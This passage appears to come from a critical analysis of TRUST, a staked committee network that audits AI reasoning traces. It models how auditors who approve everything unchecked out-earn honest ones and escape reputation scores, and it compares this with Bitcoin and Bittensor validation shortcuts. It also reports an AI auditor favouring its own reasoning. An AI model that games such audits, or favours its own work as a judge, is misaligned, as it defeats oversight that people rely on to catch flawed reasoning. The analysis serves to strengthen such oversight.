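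Customers may well notice that fewer audits wrongly fail sound reasoning before they notice that more errors are missed. This is because a provider has good reason to complain when its sound reasoning fails an audit, while a missed error may never be discovered.

Missed errors also affect later votes. The audit form that Huang and colleagues designed for human auditors shows each segment with the earlier steps it depends on, labeled as verified. If a committee has approved a false step, the next auditors see it with that label, and a careful auditor may approve a valid inference from it. In the Alec example, an auditor told that the total of 35 votes has been verified would correctly find that 45 − 35 = 10.

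Separate errors give the network several chances to reject a flawed trace, but rubber-stampers weaken this protection even faster than they weaken detection of a single error. Suppose a trace contains three unrelated errors, and rejecting any one of them is enough to reject the trace. The chance that honest committees approve all three is 0.16³, or about 0.4%. At φ = 20%, it is 0.39³, or about 5.9%, nearly 14 times as high.

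### A stricter threshold

The 2026 version requires approvals from at least 66% of a committee, weighted by stake. With five equal stakes, that means four approvals out of five. The false approval rate is then 5v⁴(1 − v) + v⁵, which gives much lower figures:

| Rubber-stampers (φ) | Flawed segments approved | Correct segments approved | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 52.8% | 61.6% |
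| 10% | 6.6% | 59.1% | 65.9% |
| 15% | 9.1% | 62.2% | 68.0% |
| 20% | 12.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% |
| 30% | 20.0% | 71.7% | 73.3% |

At φ = 20%, the committee approves 12% of flawed segments instead of 39%. The relative increase is greater than before, since the rate doubles at φ ≈ 9% and nearly quadruples at φ = 20%.

Under the stricter rule, however, an honest committee approves only 53% of correct segments, because human auditors with a 30% error rate don't agree often enough to produce four approvals reliably. This makes rubber-stampers look even more useful. Accuracy rises by more than eight points between φ = 0 and φ = 20%, and a committee made up entirely of rubber-stampers would be 80% accurate, compared with 62% for an honest one.

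Huang and colleagues claim correctness with up to 30% adversarial participation. When 30% of human auditors are rubber-stampers, a five-person committee approves a fifth of flawed segments under the strict rule and about half under a simple majority.

### Scoring votes against the consensus

The previous section scored votes against the truth, which the network normally can't observe. The 2026 version explicitly counts a vote as incorrect if it disagrees with the consensus, so an auditor's pay depends on how the other members vote.

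Suppose that one of five auditors knows a segment is flawed, and a simple majority decides. The auditor's vote will match the verdict if at least two of the other four vote the same way. With no rubber-stampers and ε = 0.30, a rejection matches 92% of the time and an approval 35%. At φ = 20%, the figures are 77% and 59%. At φ = 30%, they are 67% and 70%, so the auditor would do better to approve a segment they know is flawed.

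The two votes are equally good bets when v is exactly 50%, which happens at

φ = (0.5 − ε) / (1 − ε)

For ε = 0.30 this is 28.6%. Above that level the network penalizes honest dissent more often than it penalizes silence.

The share of rubber-stampers at which approving becomes the better bet depends on how hard the error is to see. If every honest auditor would spot it, that share is half the seats. If honest auditors miss it 40% of the time, the share falls to 17%. If they miss it more than half the time, a lone expert who spots it should expect to lose even on a committee with no rubber-stampers. A network would presumably most want to pay experts to catch these errors.

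The tipping point and the best lazy strategy are both different under the four-of-five rule. The table shows how often an auditor's vote matches the committee's verdict when the auditor joins four others drawn from the pool and the base rate is 80%.

| Rule and strategy | φ = 0% | φ = 20% | φ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority: approve everything | 80.3% | 88.2% | 94.3% |
| Simple majority: check honestly (ε = 0.30) | 74.6% | 73.7% | 71.1% |
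| Simple majority: reject everything | 46.2% | 35.0% | 23.3% |
| Four of five: approve everything | 53.8% | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Four of five: check honestly (ε = 0.30) | 69.1% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| Four of five: reject everything | 80.6% | 72.6% | 61.6% |

Under a simple majority, each additional rubber-stamper makes rubber-stamping more attractive. With the reward and penalty from TRUST's worked example, and before subtracting any cost of checking, a rubber-stamper earns 0.49 more per segment than an honest auditor at φ = 0 and 1.24 more at φ = 20%.

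Under the four-of-five rule, honest committees fail so many segments that an auditor matches the verdict most often by rejecting everything when φ is below about 19%. Between about 19% and 38%, honest checking matches most often, but only by a few points, and the advantage would disappear if checking took modest effort. Above 38%, approving everything matches most often. An auditor who is certain that a segment is flawed should still reject it until φ reaches about 62%.

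These figures are based on reading "consensus" as the committee's verdict. Huang and colleagues don't discuss a vote of three to two in favor, where most members approve but the segment fails. If the network instead scored each vote by whether it matched the majority, the simple-majority rows would apply at any passing threshold.

### When everyone else is lazy

Under either rule, if all five members rubber-stamp, none of them gains by starting to check. When the other four approve everything, the segment passes regardless of the fifth member's vote, so approving is always scored as correct and rejecting as wrong.

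*CountChain* (Nassirzadeh, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trap in a network that counts events such as online ad views. All participants receive the raw data. One claims that an event happened, and randomly chosen verifiers vote True or False. To vote True, a verifier has to find the event's identifier in its own records and submit it as proof. A verifier that does nothing counts as voting False.

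If the majority votes True, verifiers who voted True gain a point and those who voted False lose a point and their stake. If the majority votes False, verifiers' points don't change, but the participant who made the claim loses two points and a stake. Let p be the share of claims that are true and c the effort of searching the records, measured in points. When everyone else is honest, a verifier who searches earns p − c on average and one who does nothing earns −p, so searching is better whenever 2p > c. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the honest verifier gains 0.7 points on average and the idle one loses 0.8.

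But if everyone else is idle, every claim fails. An idle verifier then earns 0 and an honest one loses 0.1, so idling is the best reply. Nassirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this second equilibrium, although their theorem concerns only the honest equilibrium. A real network would settle into one or the other depending on what its members expect of each other.

CountChain prevents rubber-stamping by requiring proof for every True vote. A lazy verifier can only vote False, which at least can't add a false event to the count. TRUST has no equivalent safeguard, since there is usually no short proof that reasoning is sound, and auditors can approve a segment without checking it. A lone honest auditor also risks more in TRUST. An honest verifier in CountChain's idle equilibrium loses only the effort spent searching, while an honest TRUST auditor who rejects a flawed segment against four approvals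 may also lose part of their stake.

CountChain also illustrates how bad votes add to honest mistakes. Nassirzadeh and colleagues calculate that if 66 of 200 participants are dishonest, they will hold at least eight of 14 committee seats about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that everyone else always votes correctly, but they also recommend participants who vote correctly at least 85% of the time. If honest participants vote wrongly 15% of the time, the chance of at least eight wrong votes is roughly 21%.

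The main experiments used only valid events, so they couldn't reveal false approvals. The only error a committee could make in those tests was failing to count a valid event.

### Growth through stake

The network's rules can also raise φ over time. TRUST draws auditors in proportion to their stake and also weights their votes by it. An auditor who doubles their stake is chosen about twice as often, and their vote counts up to twice as much, so they have roughly four times the influence. The relevant φ is therefore the rubber-stampers' share of the stake, and even that understates their influence if they hold large individual stakes.

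Suppose a committee has one rubber-stamper and four honest auditors, each with a 30% error rate. With equal stakes, a flawed segment passes only if at least three of the honest auditors make a mistake, which happens 8.4% of the time. If the rubber-stamper holds 40% of the stake and the others hold 15% each, two mistakes are enough, because the approving stake is then 40 + 15 + 15 = 70%. The false approval rate rises to 34.8%.

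Rubber-stampers who earn more than honest auditors can also buy more stake. In the earlier example, rubber-stampers made 4.38 per segment and honest auditors with a 30% error rate made 3.50. If everyone reinvests all their earnings and seats are proportional to stake, the rubber-stampers' stake grows 25% faster. Reinvestment alone raises φ slowly. By the time φ went from 10% to 20%, honest auditors' stakes would have grown about 25-fold.

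The cost of checking makes φ rise much faster. If a check costs the honest auditor 2 per segment, only 1.50 is left to reinvest, and φ reaches 20% by the time honest stakes have grown by about 53%. Honest auditors who live on this income will reinvest even less. Some may leave, which raises φ even if no rubber-stamper buys more stake.

Huang and colleagues mention capping stakes to prevent concentration. A cap would stop one wealthy auditor from dominating committees, as in the 40% example, but it wouldn't limit the combined share of many small rubber-stampers. In their design, auditors also split 70% of customers' fees in proportion to both stake and accuracy, so the same reinvested earnings could raise an auditor's income in more than one way.

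### What TRUST's committee model leaves out

Both versions of TRUST include a formula for a committee's reliability. In it, auditors are either malicious and always vote wrongly, or honest and vote correctly with probability 1 − ε. A segment "passes" if the number of correct votes reaches the threshold.

The formula has no base rate and doesn't distinguish correct segments from flawed ones, so it can't represent an auditor who approves everything. Such an auditor votes like a perfect honest auditor on correct segments and exactly like a malicious one on flawed segments. Treating rubber-stampers as ordinary auditors with a 20% error rate doesn't help, because the formula then gives five of them a 74% chance of casting at least four correct votes, compared with 53% for five honest auditors, even though the rubber-stampers would approve every error.

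Counting correct votes also gives the wrong answer for flawed segments under the four-of-five rule. Two rejections are enough to stop such a segment, so an honest committee stops 96.9% of them, but the formula gives 52.8% because it requires four correct votes.

The 2026 version labels a reviewer who approves invalid work "negligent", but it applies the term to AI agents whose work the network audits, not to the network's own auditors.

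The paper's numerical example of the formula also appears to be wrong. It has five human auditors, a 30% error rate, a 10% chance that each is malicious and a threshold of four correct votes. Huang and colleagues give the result as 0.847. But each auditor votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the chance of at least four correct votes is

5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ = 0.39

A simple majority would give 0.73, and a simple majority without malicious auditors 0.84, so neither change explains the published number exactly.

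TRUST accepts a trace only if every segment on the main line of argument passes. If two of those segments go to human auditors, a valid trace would pass both about 72% of the time under the published figure and 15% under the recalculated one. An operator who saw 85% of valid traces fail would be under pressure to lower the threshold, or would at least welcome some auditors who approve more.

### The corruption test

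Huang and colleagues tested TRUST's resistance to bad auditors by flipping between 5% and 20% of segment-level votes on the 200 labeled samples. TRUST's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 63.4% at the 20% rate. They conclude that its accuracy falls more slowly than that of the alternatives, which widens its lead.

The published numbers don't support this. TRUST's lead over majority voting by several models shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.0, and TRUST loses more points than any other method. The results almost exactly match what would happen if someone flipped 20% of each method's final verdicts at random. A fifth of its right answers would become wrong and a fifth of its wrong answers would become right, so its new accuracy would be 0.6 times the old one plus 20 points.

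| Method | No flips | 20% flipped, reported | 20% of verdicts flipped, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 72.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Majority of models | 68.7% | 61.4% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B alone | 67.7% | 60.5% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-3B alone | 52.1% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Unanimous vote of models | 45.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |

The match suggests that the test flipped each method's verdicts after combining the votes. If so, the test can't show whether a committee can still reach the right verdict when some votes are bad, because the votes had already been combined. The method that required a unanimous vote even improved slightly, because random flips pull every score towards 50%.

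Flipping votes would be a poor way to model rubber-stamping because it also turns approvals into rejections. If honest auditors with a 30% error rate cast 100 votes at a base rate of 80%, an average of 62 are approvals and 38 are rejections. Replacing a fifth of the auditors with rubber-stampers turns about 8 of those rejections into approvals. Flipping a fifth of the votes does the same, but also turns about 12 approvals into rejections.

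The share of correct votes falls from 70% to 62% with flipping but rises to 72% with rubber-stamping. Yet the false approval rate of a five-person majority is higher with rubber-stamping (39%) than with flipping (28%). A test based on accuracy would therefore flag flipping but miss rubber-stamping, the more harmful of the two.

### How good the AI auditors are

All these figures depend on how often honest auditors are wrong. An appendix to the 2025 paper replaces the assumed 5% error rate with zero for language models. It calls them "verifiable, hence always correct" and leaves them out of the analysis of incentives. But the single models in the paper's main experiment were wrong 32–48% of the time.

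The best of those models is 67.7% accurate. If it were equally accurate on correct and flawed segments, five auditors like it would approve 19.5% of flawed segments by simple majority, compared with 0.12% at the assumed error rate. If 20% of auditors were rubber-stampers (φ = 20%), they would approve 42%, compared with 9.3%. For auditors as weak as LLaMA-3B, the tipping point for honest dissent would be φ = 4%.

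A second experiment produced even lower scores. Huang and colleagues had models audit reasoning on 200 questions from four fields, and single models were right between 15% and 61% of the time. TRUST scored 34%. The best single auditor, GPT-OSS-20B, also approved its own reasoning 44 percentage points more often than another model's. An auditor with that bias partly rubber-stamps one provider's work even though it really does process every segment. (A later section covers other evidence on AI judges.)

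These models were small by 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably do better. But the 2026 version calls the 5% figure empirical without describing the test behind it, so the figure can't be taken as a measurement of better models.

The binomial formula also assumes that honest auditors make independent mistakes. Huang and colleagues recognize that several language models may make the same mistake, and suggest using different model families and adding correlation to the formula, but they don't calculate the effect. In the extreme case, all five auditors run the same model and always agree, so the committee is no better than one auditor. At a 5% error rate, it would approve 5% of flawed segments, over 40 times the 0.12% expected if their mistakes were independent.

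The paper's results hint that auditors' errors are correlated. It lists five single models as auditors. If the majority vote combined those five, and their errors were independent and equally common on correct and flawed segments, the vote should have been right about 74% of the time. It scored 68.7%, only one percentage point above the best single model.

Auditors can also err together because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all flawed segments contain easy errors, which honest auditors miss 10% of the time, and the other half contain hard errors, which they miss 50% of the time. The average miss rate is still 30%, but an honest committee deciding by simple majority then approves 25% of flawed segments instead of 16%. If 20% of auditors are rubber-stampers, false approvals rise from 50% to 68% for hard errors and from 0.9% to 13.8% for easy ones. The relative increase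 is much larger for easy errors, which an honest committee would almost always have caught.

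## Why reputation scores may not remove rubber-stampers

TRUST gives every human auditor a reputation score, and Huang and colleagues expect rubber-stamping to pay only until that score has collapsed. The score, r, changes after each vote:

r(t + 1) = (1 − γ) × r(t) + γ × [1 if the vote was scored correct, otherwise 0]

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of the newest vote. The 2025 paper doesn't specify a value, and the 2026 version sets a default of 0.1. With that default, an auditor's score of 0.80 rises to 0.82 after a correct vote and falls to 0.72 after a wrong one.

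Reputation scores track accuracy reasonably well, but a rubber-stamper is often more accurate than an honest auditor. When it isn't, the network has to score and pay for many votes before it can tell the two apart.

### Where the score settles

If an auditor has accuracy a and current score r, the next score will on average be (1 − γ) × r + γ × a. This equals r only when r = a, so the expected score settles at the auditor's accuracy, regardless of γ or the starting score. With γ = 0.1, each vote closes a tenth of the expected gap between score and accuracy, which closes half the gap after about 7 votes and nine-tenths after about 22.

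With votes scored against the truth, as before, a rubber-stamper therefore settles near 0.80 at a base rate of 80%, and an honest auditor with a 30% error rate settles near 0.70. A designer has no good cutoff for expelling auditors with low scores. A cutoff of 0.75 would catch the honest auditor most of the time. A lower one would still tend to catch the honest auditor first, because both scores fluctuate. With γ = 0.1, a score is about as noisy as a plain average of 19 votes, so it typically strays from its long-run level by 0.09 for the rubber-stamper and 0.11 for the honest auditor. At any moment, the honest auditor has about a 17% chance of being below 0.60, and the rubber-stamper has a 2–3% chance.

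A rubber-stamper's score almost never gets very low. Falling from 0.80 to below 0.30 without a single correct vote takes ten wrong votes in a row, since 0.80 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.28. At b = 80%, the probability of such a run is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The score can also fall below 0.30 over a longer run that includes a few correct votes, but even counting those runs, the chance that it is below 0.30 at a random moment is only about one in a million. An auditor voting on 60 segments an hour without a break would need almost two years to cast a million votes.

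Under TRUST's rule, then, a rubber-stamper's score does not tend to fall to the "critically low levels" that Huang and colleagues expect to end the profits. It would settle below 0.30 only if fewer than 30% of segments were correct, far below their range of 70–85%.

If the network scores auditors by comparing their votes with the consensus, each auditor's score settles at how often they agree with the committee. When 20% of auditors are rubber-stampers, a simple-majority rule would put the rubber-stamper's score even further ahead of the honest auditor's. The four-of-five rule would score the honest auditor higher than the rubber-stamper, but an auditor who rejected everything would score about as high as the honest one.

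### How little the score affects pay

Neither version of TRUST has a rule that expels auditors with low reputations. The network picks committees and weights votes by stake, and the reputation score affects payment only by changing the chance of slashing. A rubber-stamper at b = 80% earns 4.48 per segment with a perfect reputation and 4.00 with none, so losing its entire reputation cuts its pay by about 11%.

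The 2026 version raises the minimum chance of slashing, which halves the range over which reputation can matter. A rubber-stamper now loses at most 0.24 per segment from having the worst possible score.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that the network could give easier tasks to auditors who perform poorly. That makes sense for an honest auditor who is tired or finds the tasks too hard, but it would reward a rubber-stamper, because easy segments are more often correct. If the network moved a low-scoring rubber-stamper from a pool where 80% of segments are correct to one where 90% are, its score would recover to about 0.90 and its pay would rise from 4.38 to 5.22, even though it still read nothing.

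### The simulation without a rubber-stamper

In their 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues simulate honest, malicious and guessing auditors, tracking the auditors' reputations as well as their earnings. They report that the reputation scores separate by themselves, as honest auditors build up high reputations and the others quickly lose credibility.

The update rule predicts roughly this outcome. Malicious auditors' scores should go to 0, guessers' scores to 0.50, and the scores of honest auditors with the paper's 30% error rate to 0.70. With γ = 0.1, the scores of guessers and honest auditors would overlap somewhat, and a guesser would have the higher score about one time in ten.

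But guessers are a poor proxy for rubber-stampers. Tossing a coin gives 50% accuracy whatever the base rate, and a lazy auditor can do better with no more effort. At b = 80%, approving a random 90% of segments gives 74% accuracy, and approving all of them gives 80%. The simulation left out the obvious lazy strategy of approving everything. On these numbers, a fourth curve for auditors who do that would have settled above the curve for honest auditors.

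### How long detection takes

Reputation scores rank honest auditors above rubber-stampers when the honest auditors are accurate enough. With a 5% error rate, honest auditors' scores settle near 0.95, well above the rubber-stamper's 0.80. The remaining problem is how many votes it takes to be sure whether a record belongs to an honest auditor or a rubber-stamper.

Suppose the network starts with even odds that an auditor is a rubber-stamper. A rubber-stamper is wrong on 20% of votes and a careful auditor on 5%, so each wrong vote multiplies those odds by 4. Each correct vote multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The network keeps updating the odds until they reach 99 to 1 either way.

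A rubber-stamper gets between six and seven of its first 33 votes wrong on average, which is just about enough to bring the odds that it is a rubber-stamper to 99 to 1. Detection therefore takes roughly 33 scored segments, which is close to the best that any test based on accuracy can do. A test that fixed the number of votes in advance would need about 90 for the same reliability.

Thirty-three votes are too few if rubber-stampers are rare. If only one auditor in ten is a rubber-stamper, the network should start with odds of 1 to 9 that a given auditor is one, and it needs about 49 votes to reach 99% confidence.

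The number also depends heavily on the base rate. The next table compares rubber-stampers with careful auditors with a 5% error rate. The last column uses the reward and penalty from TRUST's worked example, with a minimum slashing chance of 0.20.

| Base rate | Votes needed for 99-to-1 odds | Rubber-stamper's earnings by then |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 49 |
| 80% | 33 | 145 |
| 85% | 65 | 312 |
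| 90% | 222 | 1,158 |
| 95% | Never | No limit |

When 95% of segments are sound, rubber-stampers and honest auditors have the same accuracy, so their scores can't distinguish them, however many votes they cast. Better models therefore make rubber-stampers harder to detect as well as better paid. [Planted errors](#) can reduce the number of votes needed to detect them by making flawed segments more common in an auditor's queue.

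Such a test would also wrongly flag less accurate honest auditors. The calculation assumes that everyone is either 95% or 80% accurate. An honest auditor with a 30% error rate votes wrongly more often than the rubber-stamper does, so the odds against this auditor would reach 99 to 1 after about 16 votes, about half as many as it takes to catch the rubber-stamper.

The test could also wrongly expel careful auditors. They would pass after about 49 votes on average, but each test has up to a 1% chance of failing them. At the worked example's pace of 1,440 segments a day, a network that kept restarting the test would run it about 30 times a day on each careful auditor, who could then have up to a one in four chance of being wrongly expelled each day. The network could demand odds of 9,999 to 1 instead, which would cut false alarms about a hundredfold but double the time to catch a rubber-stamper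 to about 66 votes.

### Choosing γ

TRUST's reputation score is less precise than this test because it gives votes less weight as they age. At γ = 0.1, a vote cast 22 segments ago counts a tenth as much as the newest one. However long the auditor has been working, the score is never much more informative than an average of 19 votes, which isn't enough to tell 95% from 80% reliably. A smaller γ reduces the noise but makes the score slower to respond.

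| γ | Votes to close half of a gap | Plain average with the same noise | Typical deviation at 80% accuracy | Score after one wrong vote from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 199 votes | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 99 votes | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 19 votes | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 6 votes | 0.17 | 0.67 |

A cutoff of 0.875 would be halfway between the two accuracies. With γ = 0.1, one mistake lowers a careful auditor's score from 0.95 to 0.855, so almost any error would put them below the cutoff for a vote or two. With γ = 0.02, careful auditors would rarely drop below the cutoff and rubber-stampers would rarely get above it. But a rubber-stamper who joined with a perfect score would take about 49 votes to fall to the cutoff, compared with 9 or 10 at γ = 0.1.

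So if honest auditors are accurate, a γ of around 0.02 looks better than the default. It doesn't help the honest auditor with a 30% error rate, because changing γ affects how quickly scores reach their long-run levels and how much they fluctuate there, but not the levels themselves, which are still 0.80 and 0.70.

### Earnings before removal

Suppose TRUST added the missing rule, and expelled an auditor and took their whole stake once the odds that they were rubber-stamping reached 99 to 1. At b = 80%, a rubber-stamper would by then have collected about 158 in rewards and lost about 14 in ordinary penalties. This leaves the 145 in the table, earned in 33 minutes at 60 segments an hour.

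The whole episode then loses money only if the stake is worth more than about 145, or 24 rewards. It is unknown whether TRUST's stakes are that large, since Huang and colleagues describe the required stake only as low for programs, medium for language models and high for human experts.

A smaller stake might be enough to persuade a capable auditor to do the work properly. A careful auditor with a 5% error rate earns 1.23 more per segment than a rubber-stamper, before subtracting the cost of checking, c. Skipping the work over 33 segments therefore gains 33 × (c − 1.23). If a check costs 2, the gain is about 25, and any larger stake makes honest work the better choice. A stake of that size doesn't deter people who could never reach 95% accuracy, since their alternative is to stay out of the network and earn nothing.

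The requirement applies to each account separately. Because seats are proportional to stake, ten accounts with stakes of 100 together get as many seats as one account with a stake of 1,000, but the network has to build up evidence against each of the ten separately. Their owner would earn about 1,450 before losing all ten stakes, and come out 450 ahead. With a single account, the owner would earn 145 and lose 1,000. A high minimum stake per account prevents this, while a cap on large stakes would push big holders towards splitting.

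### Coming back under a new name

A rubber-stamper with a score of 0.80 has no bad reputation to escape. But if a network finds a way to identify and expel rubber-stampers, they can try to register again. Researchers who study online reputation call leaving and rejoining to shed a bad record "whitewashing".

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyze the problem as a repeated game. In each period, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Some players leave after every period and newcomers replace them.

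If names are permanent, players can easily sustain cooperation by agreeing to cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous period and to cooperate with everyone else. A player who cheats then gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, so cheating isn't worthwhile for anyone with at least an even chance of still being there. This stops working if players can change names freely. A player can cheat, change names, meet the next partner as a newcomer and cheat again, collecting a payoff of 2 every time.

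Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept bad treatment from established players for a while, because this discourages players from abandoning an established name. It also penalizes genuine newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a few malicious players, or with occasional honest mistakes, no other equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation. One equilibrium does better in theory by having everyone permanently stop cooperating after a single act of cheating, but a single accidental defection would then end all cooperation.

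The obvious way for TRUST to discourage whitewashing, or shedding a bad reputation by rejoining under a new identity, is to start newcomers with a low score. Research on file-sharing networks and online communities has looked at how low it should be. *Social Norms for Online Communities (2011)* compares starting reputations from 0 to 3 and finds that a higher one makes the community better off but also makes whitewashing more tempting. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms (2011)* proposes the highest starting reputation at which members would still lose more than they gain by whitewashing. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network (2013)* proposes adjusting the starting value continually, according to how much whitewashing occurs.

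In TRUST, starting a rubber-stamper at the lowest score, 0 instead of 0.80, would barely matter. The higher chance of slashing would cost them 0.38 on the first vote, and this cost would shrink by a tenth with each later vote. The total would be 3.84, less than the pay for one segment. An honest newcomer with a 30% error rate would lose more, about 5.04, because they would make more mistakes than the rubber-stamper while their score was low.

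An entry stake is a stronger deterrent if the network confiscates it on expulsion. Without a stake, an expelled rubber-stamper could earn another 145 under each new name. Friedman and Resnick point out that entry fees exclude people who expect to gain little from taking part. A refundable stake is less of a burden than a fee, but an expert who wants to audit a few segments a week still has to tie up the money and risks losing it to a false alarm.

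Delayed payment would work much the same way without requiring money up front. If the network always held back an auditor's pay for the last 33 segments, an average rubber-stamper would forfeit nearly everything when caught. Some would last longer than average and be paid for the extra segments, so a cautious network would hold back more. Honest newcomers would also have to wait for their pay while they checked 33 segments, which takes between half an hour and nearly three hours at one to five minutes per check.

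The network could also give newcomers' votes little weight until they have a record. This limits the damage a rubber-stamper can do each time they rejoin as a newcomer, but it reduces their income only if pay falls with voting weight. TRUST would have to change its voting rule, because it currently weights votes by stake, which gives a rich newcomer full influence from the first vote.

Huang and colleagues mention probationary periods for new auditors, which they acknowledge create a barrier to entry. They don't specify how long probation lasts or what an auditor has to do to pass. If passing depends on accuracy, probation is a bad filter for rubber-stampers. In Friedman and Resnick's game, dues deter whitewashing because anyone who starts again has to pay them. But a probationary auditor who checks 33 segments at a cost of 2 each spends 66, while a rubber-stamper spends almost nothing and,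 at b = 80%, probably has a better record than an honest newcomer with a 30% error rate.

Permanent identities would solve the re-entry problem more directly. Friedman and Resnick propose certificates that give each person a single pseudonym per community without revealing who they are, so an expelled member couldn't get a second one. TRUST's human experts already have to prove their credentials, so the network could in principle tie one account to each medical licence or doctorate, but the owner of a language-model auditor has no credential to verify. Huang and colleagues also describe the network as permissionless, with anonymous seats, and don't say whether an expelled expert could register again.

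## Where approval without checking has been observed

No published study seems to have measured rubber-stamping in a real decentralized audit of AI reasoning. Measuring it would require individual paid auditors' votes and reliable labels for the same segments. Huang and colleagues instead report the accuracy of auditing methods on labeled samples.

The closest evidence comes from two blockchain networks where participants skipped checks because doing so was profitable. AI judges and people also approve too many bad items even without a financial motive, and their votes harm a committee's decisions just as much.

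### The Bitcoin fork of July 2015

Bitcoin and Ethereum miners gain time by not checking one another's blocks. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) described this problem, the verifier's dilemma, in *Demystifying incentives in the consensus computer*. However, a miner who builds on an invalid block wastes the effort, because computers that check the rules reject everything that follows it.

In the summer of 2015, Bitcoin was adopting BIP66, a stricter rule for digital signatures. Once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks carried a new version number, upgraded miners were supposed to reject any block with the old number. The count reached 950 early on 4 July. A small miner that hadn't upgraded then produced an old-version block, and other miners built on it instead of rejecting it.

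Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists the six blocks of the first invalid chain. The pool BTC Nuggets mined the first block, F2Pool mined four of the others, and AntPool mined one. The chain grew for about 100 minutes, and a second invalid chain of three blocks followed the next day. Miners with roughly half of the network's computing power were mining without full validation at the time, although they had signaled that they would enforce the new rule.

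Miners built on unchecked blocks to save time. On the night of the first fork, Todd (2015) explained in *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations* that a miner often receives a block's short header seconds or tens of seconds before it can download and check the whole block. Miners had modified their software to start on the next block as soon as the header arrived, because profit margins were thin and a few seconds mattered. Todd added that an invalid block of any kind would have caused the same failure.

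The chain grew for 100 minutes, which a head start of a few seconds doesn't explain. The miners had plenty of time to check the first block and change course, so their software probably either never went back to check it or ignored the result.

A week later, Nathan Wilcox argued on the same mailing list that nobody can tell how many miners are skipping validation until one of them builds on an invalid block. TRUST has the same problem, because a rubber-stamper and a perfect auditor vote identically on correct segments. Garzik (2015) replied to Wilcox in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue* that the miners had been punished by losing the bitcoin from their invalid blocks.

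The losses came to more than $50,000, but they look small next to what miners earned by skipping validation. A miner who hasn't yet seen the previous block usually leaves all transactions out of the next one to avoid repeating any. Empty blocks are therefore a rough sign of mining without validation. The table shows the share of empty blocks, based on figures from BitMEX Research's *Empty Block Data by Mining Pool* (2017).

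| Pool | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntPool | 8.2% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| F2Pool | 4.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Bitfury | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All blocks | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

About 430 of the 10,851 blocks F2Pool mined in 2015 were empty, and it lost four blocks in the 4 July fork. AntPool mined about 800 empty blocks and lost one. If most of the empty blocks came from skipping validation, the losses offset about 1% of F2Pool's gain and far less of AntPool's. But many of the empty blocks may have had another cause. BitMEX Research also discusses an allegation that some pools mined them for an unrelated technical advantage, and AntPool produced them even when it had had time to validate. Counting empty blocks can also miss skipped validation. The last block of the 5 July fork contained 1,597 transactions, so its miner either hadn't upgraded or had found a way to skip validation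 and still fill the block.

Bitcoin miners' practice of building on blocks they hadn't yet validated declined without harsher penalties. The Block's *Bitcoin miners are mining fewer empty blocks in 2020* (2020) reports that 0.3% of blocks were empty in the first five months of that year, compared with 0.79% a year earlier. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so if every empty block came from a miner who hadn't yet validated the previous one, the average time spent mining before validation fell from about 19 seconds in 2015 to under 2 seconds in 2020. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Why Do Some Bitcoin Mining Pools Mine Empty Blocks*, the leading explanation for the early decline was new software that validated blocks faster. Some pools told The Block that the later drop might be chance.

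The fork resembles rubber-stamping in that invalid blocks were so rare that accepting every block was nearly always right. But Bitcoin's rules are exact, any computer can apply them with little work, and miners who accept a bad block lose money automatically. In TRUST, the committee's approval is all a segment needs, so auditors who approved a bad one would escape even the weak punishment that Bitcoin's miners faced, unless someone outside the committee found the error.

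### Score copying on Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own token for running AI models and for evaluating other people's models. It is divided into separate markets called subnets, where "miners" run the models and "validators" score them. A validator's pay depends on its stake and on how closely its scores match the stake-weighted median of all validators' scores (Lui and Sun, 2025, *Bittensor Protocol*).

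Bittensor used to make validators' scores public as soon as they were submitted, so a validator could copy other people's scores and skip the evaluation. In *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), Opentensor, which develops the network, reports observing validators do this and earn as much as honest ones, or more.

According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, documentation last updated in August 2026, many large copiers calculated the median of the public scores and submitted it. They earned higher returns on their stake than any single honest validator. Copiers could earn more because the median cancels many of the individual validators' measurement errors, so it predicts the consensus better than one honest validator's scores do.

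Opentensor's remedy was commit-reveal, in which validators submit hidden scores and reveal them later, so a copier can see only old scores. To test this, Opentensor took historical data from 30 subnets and added an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always submitted the latest consensus it could see. Opentensor then varied how long the scores stayed hidden and compared the copier's earnings per unit of stake with the median validator's.

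In 20 subnets, the copier's earnings fell below the median once the delay was long enough. A delay of only 1.2 hours was enough in five of those, and two needed 22.8 hours. In the other ten subnets, no delay that Opentensor tried was enough.

Copying can be worthwhile even when it earns less than the median. A validator who stops working can lend its stake to an honest validator, who by default keeps 18% of the earnings as a fee. Copying is therefore better than lending if it earns more than 82% of the median, which it did in all 30 subnets. In the five subnets where commit-reveal worked best, the copier still earned about 95% of the median, so honest evaluation would be more profitable there only if it cost less than about 5% of a validator's earnings.

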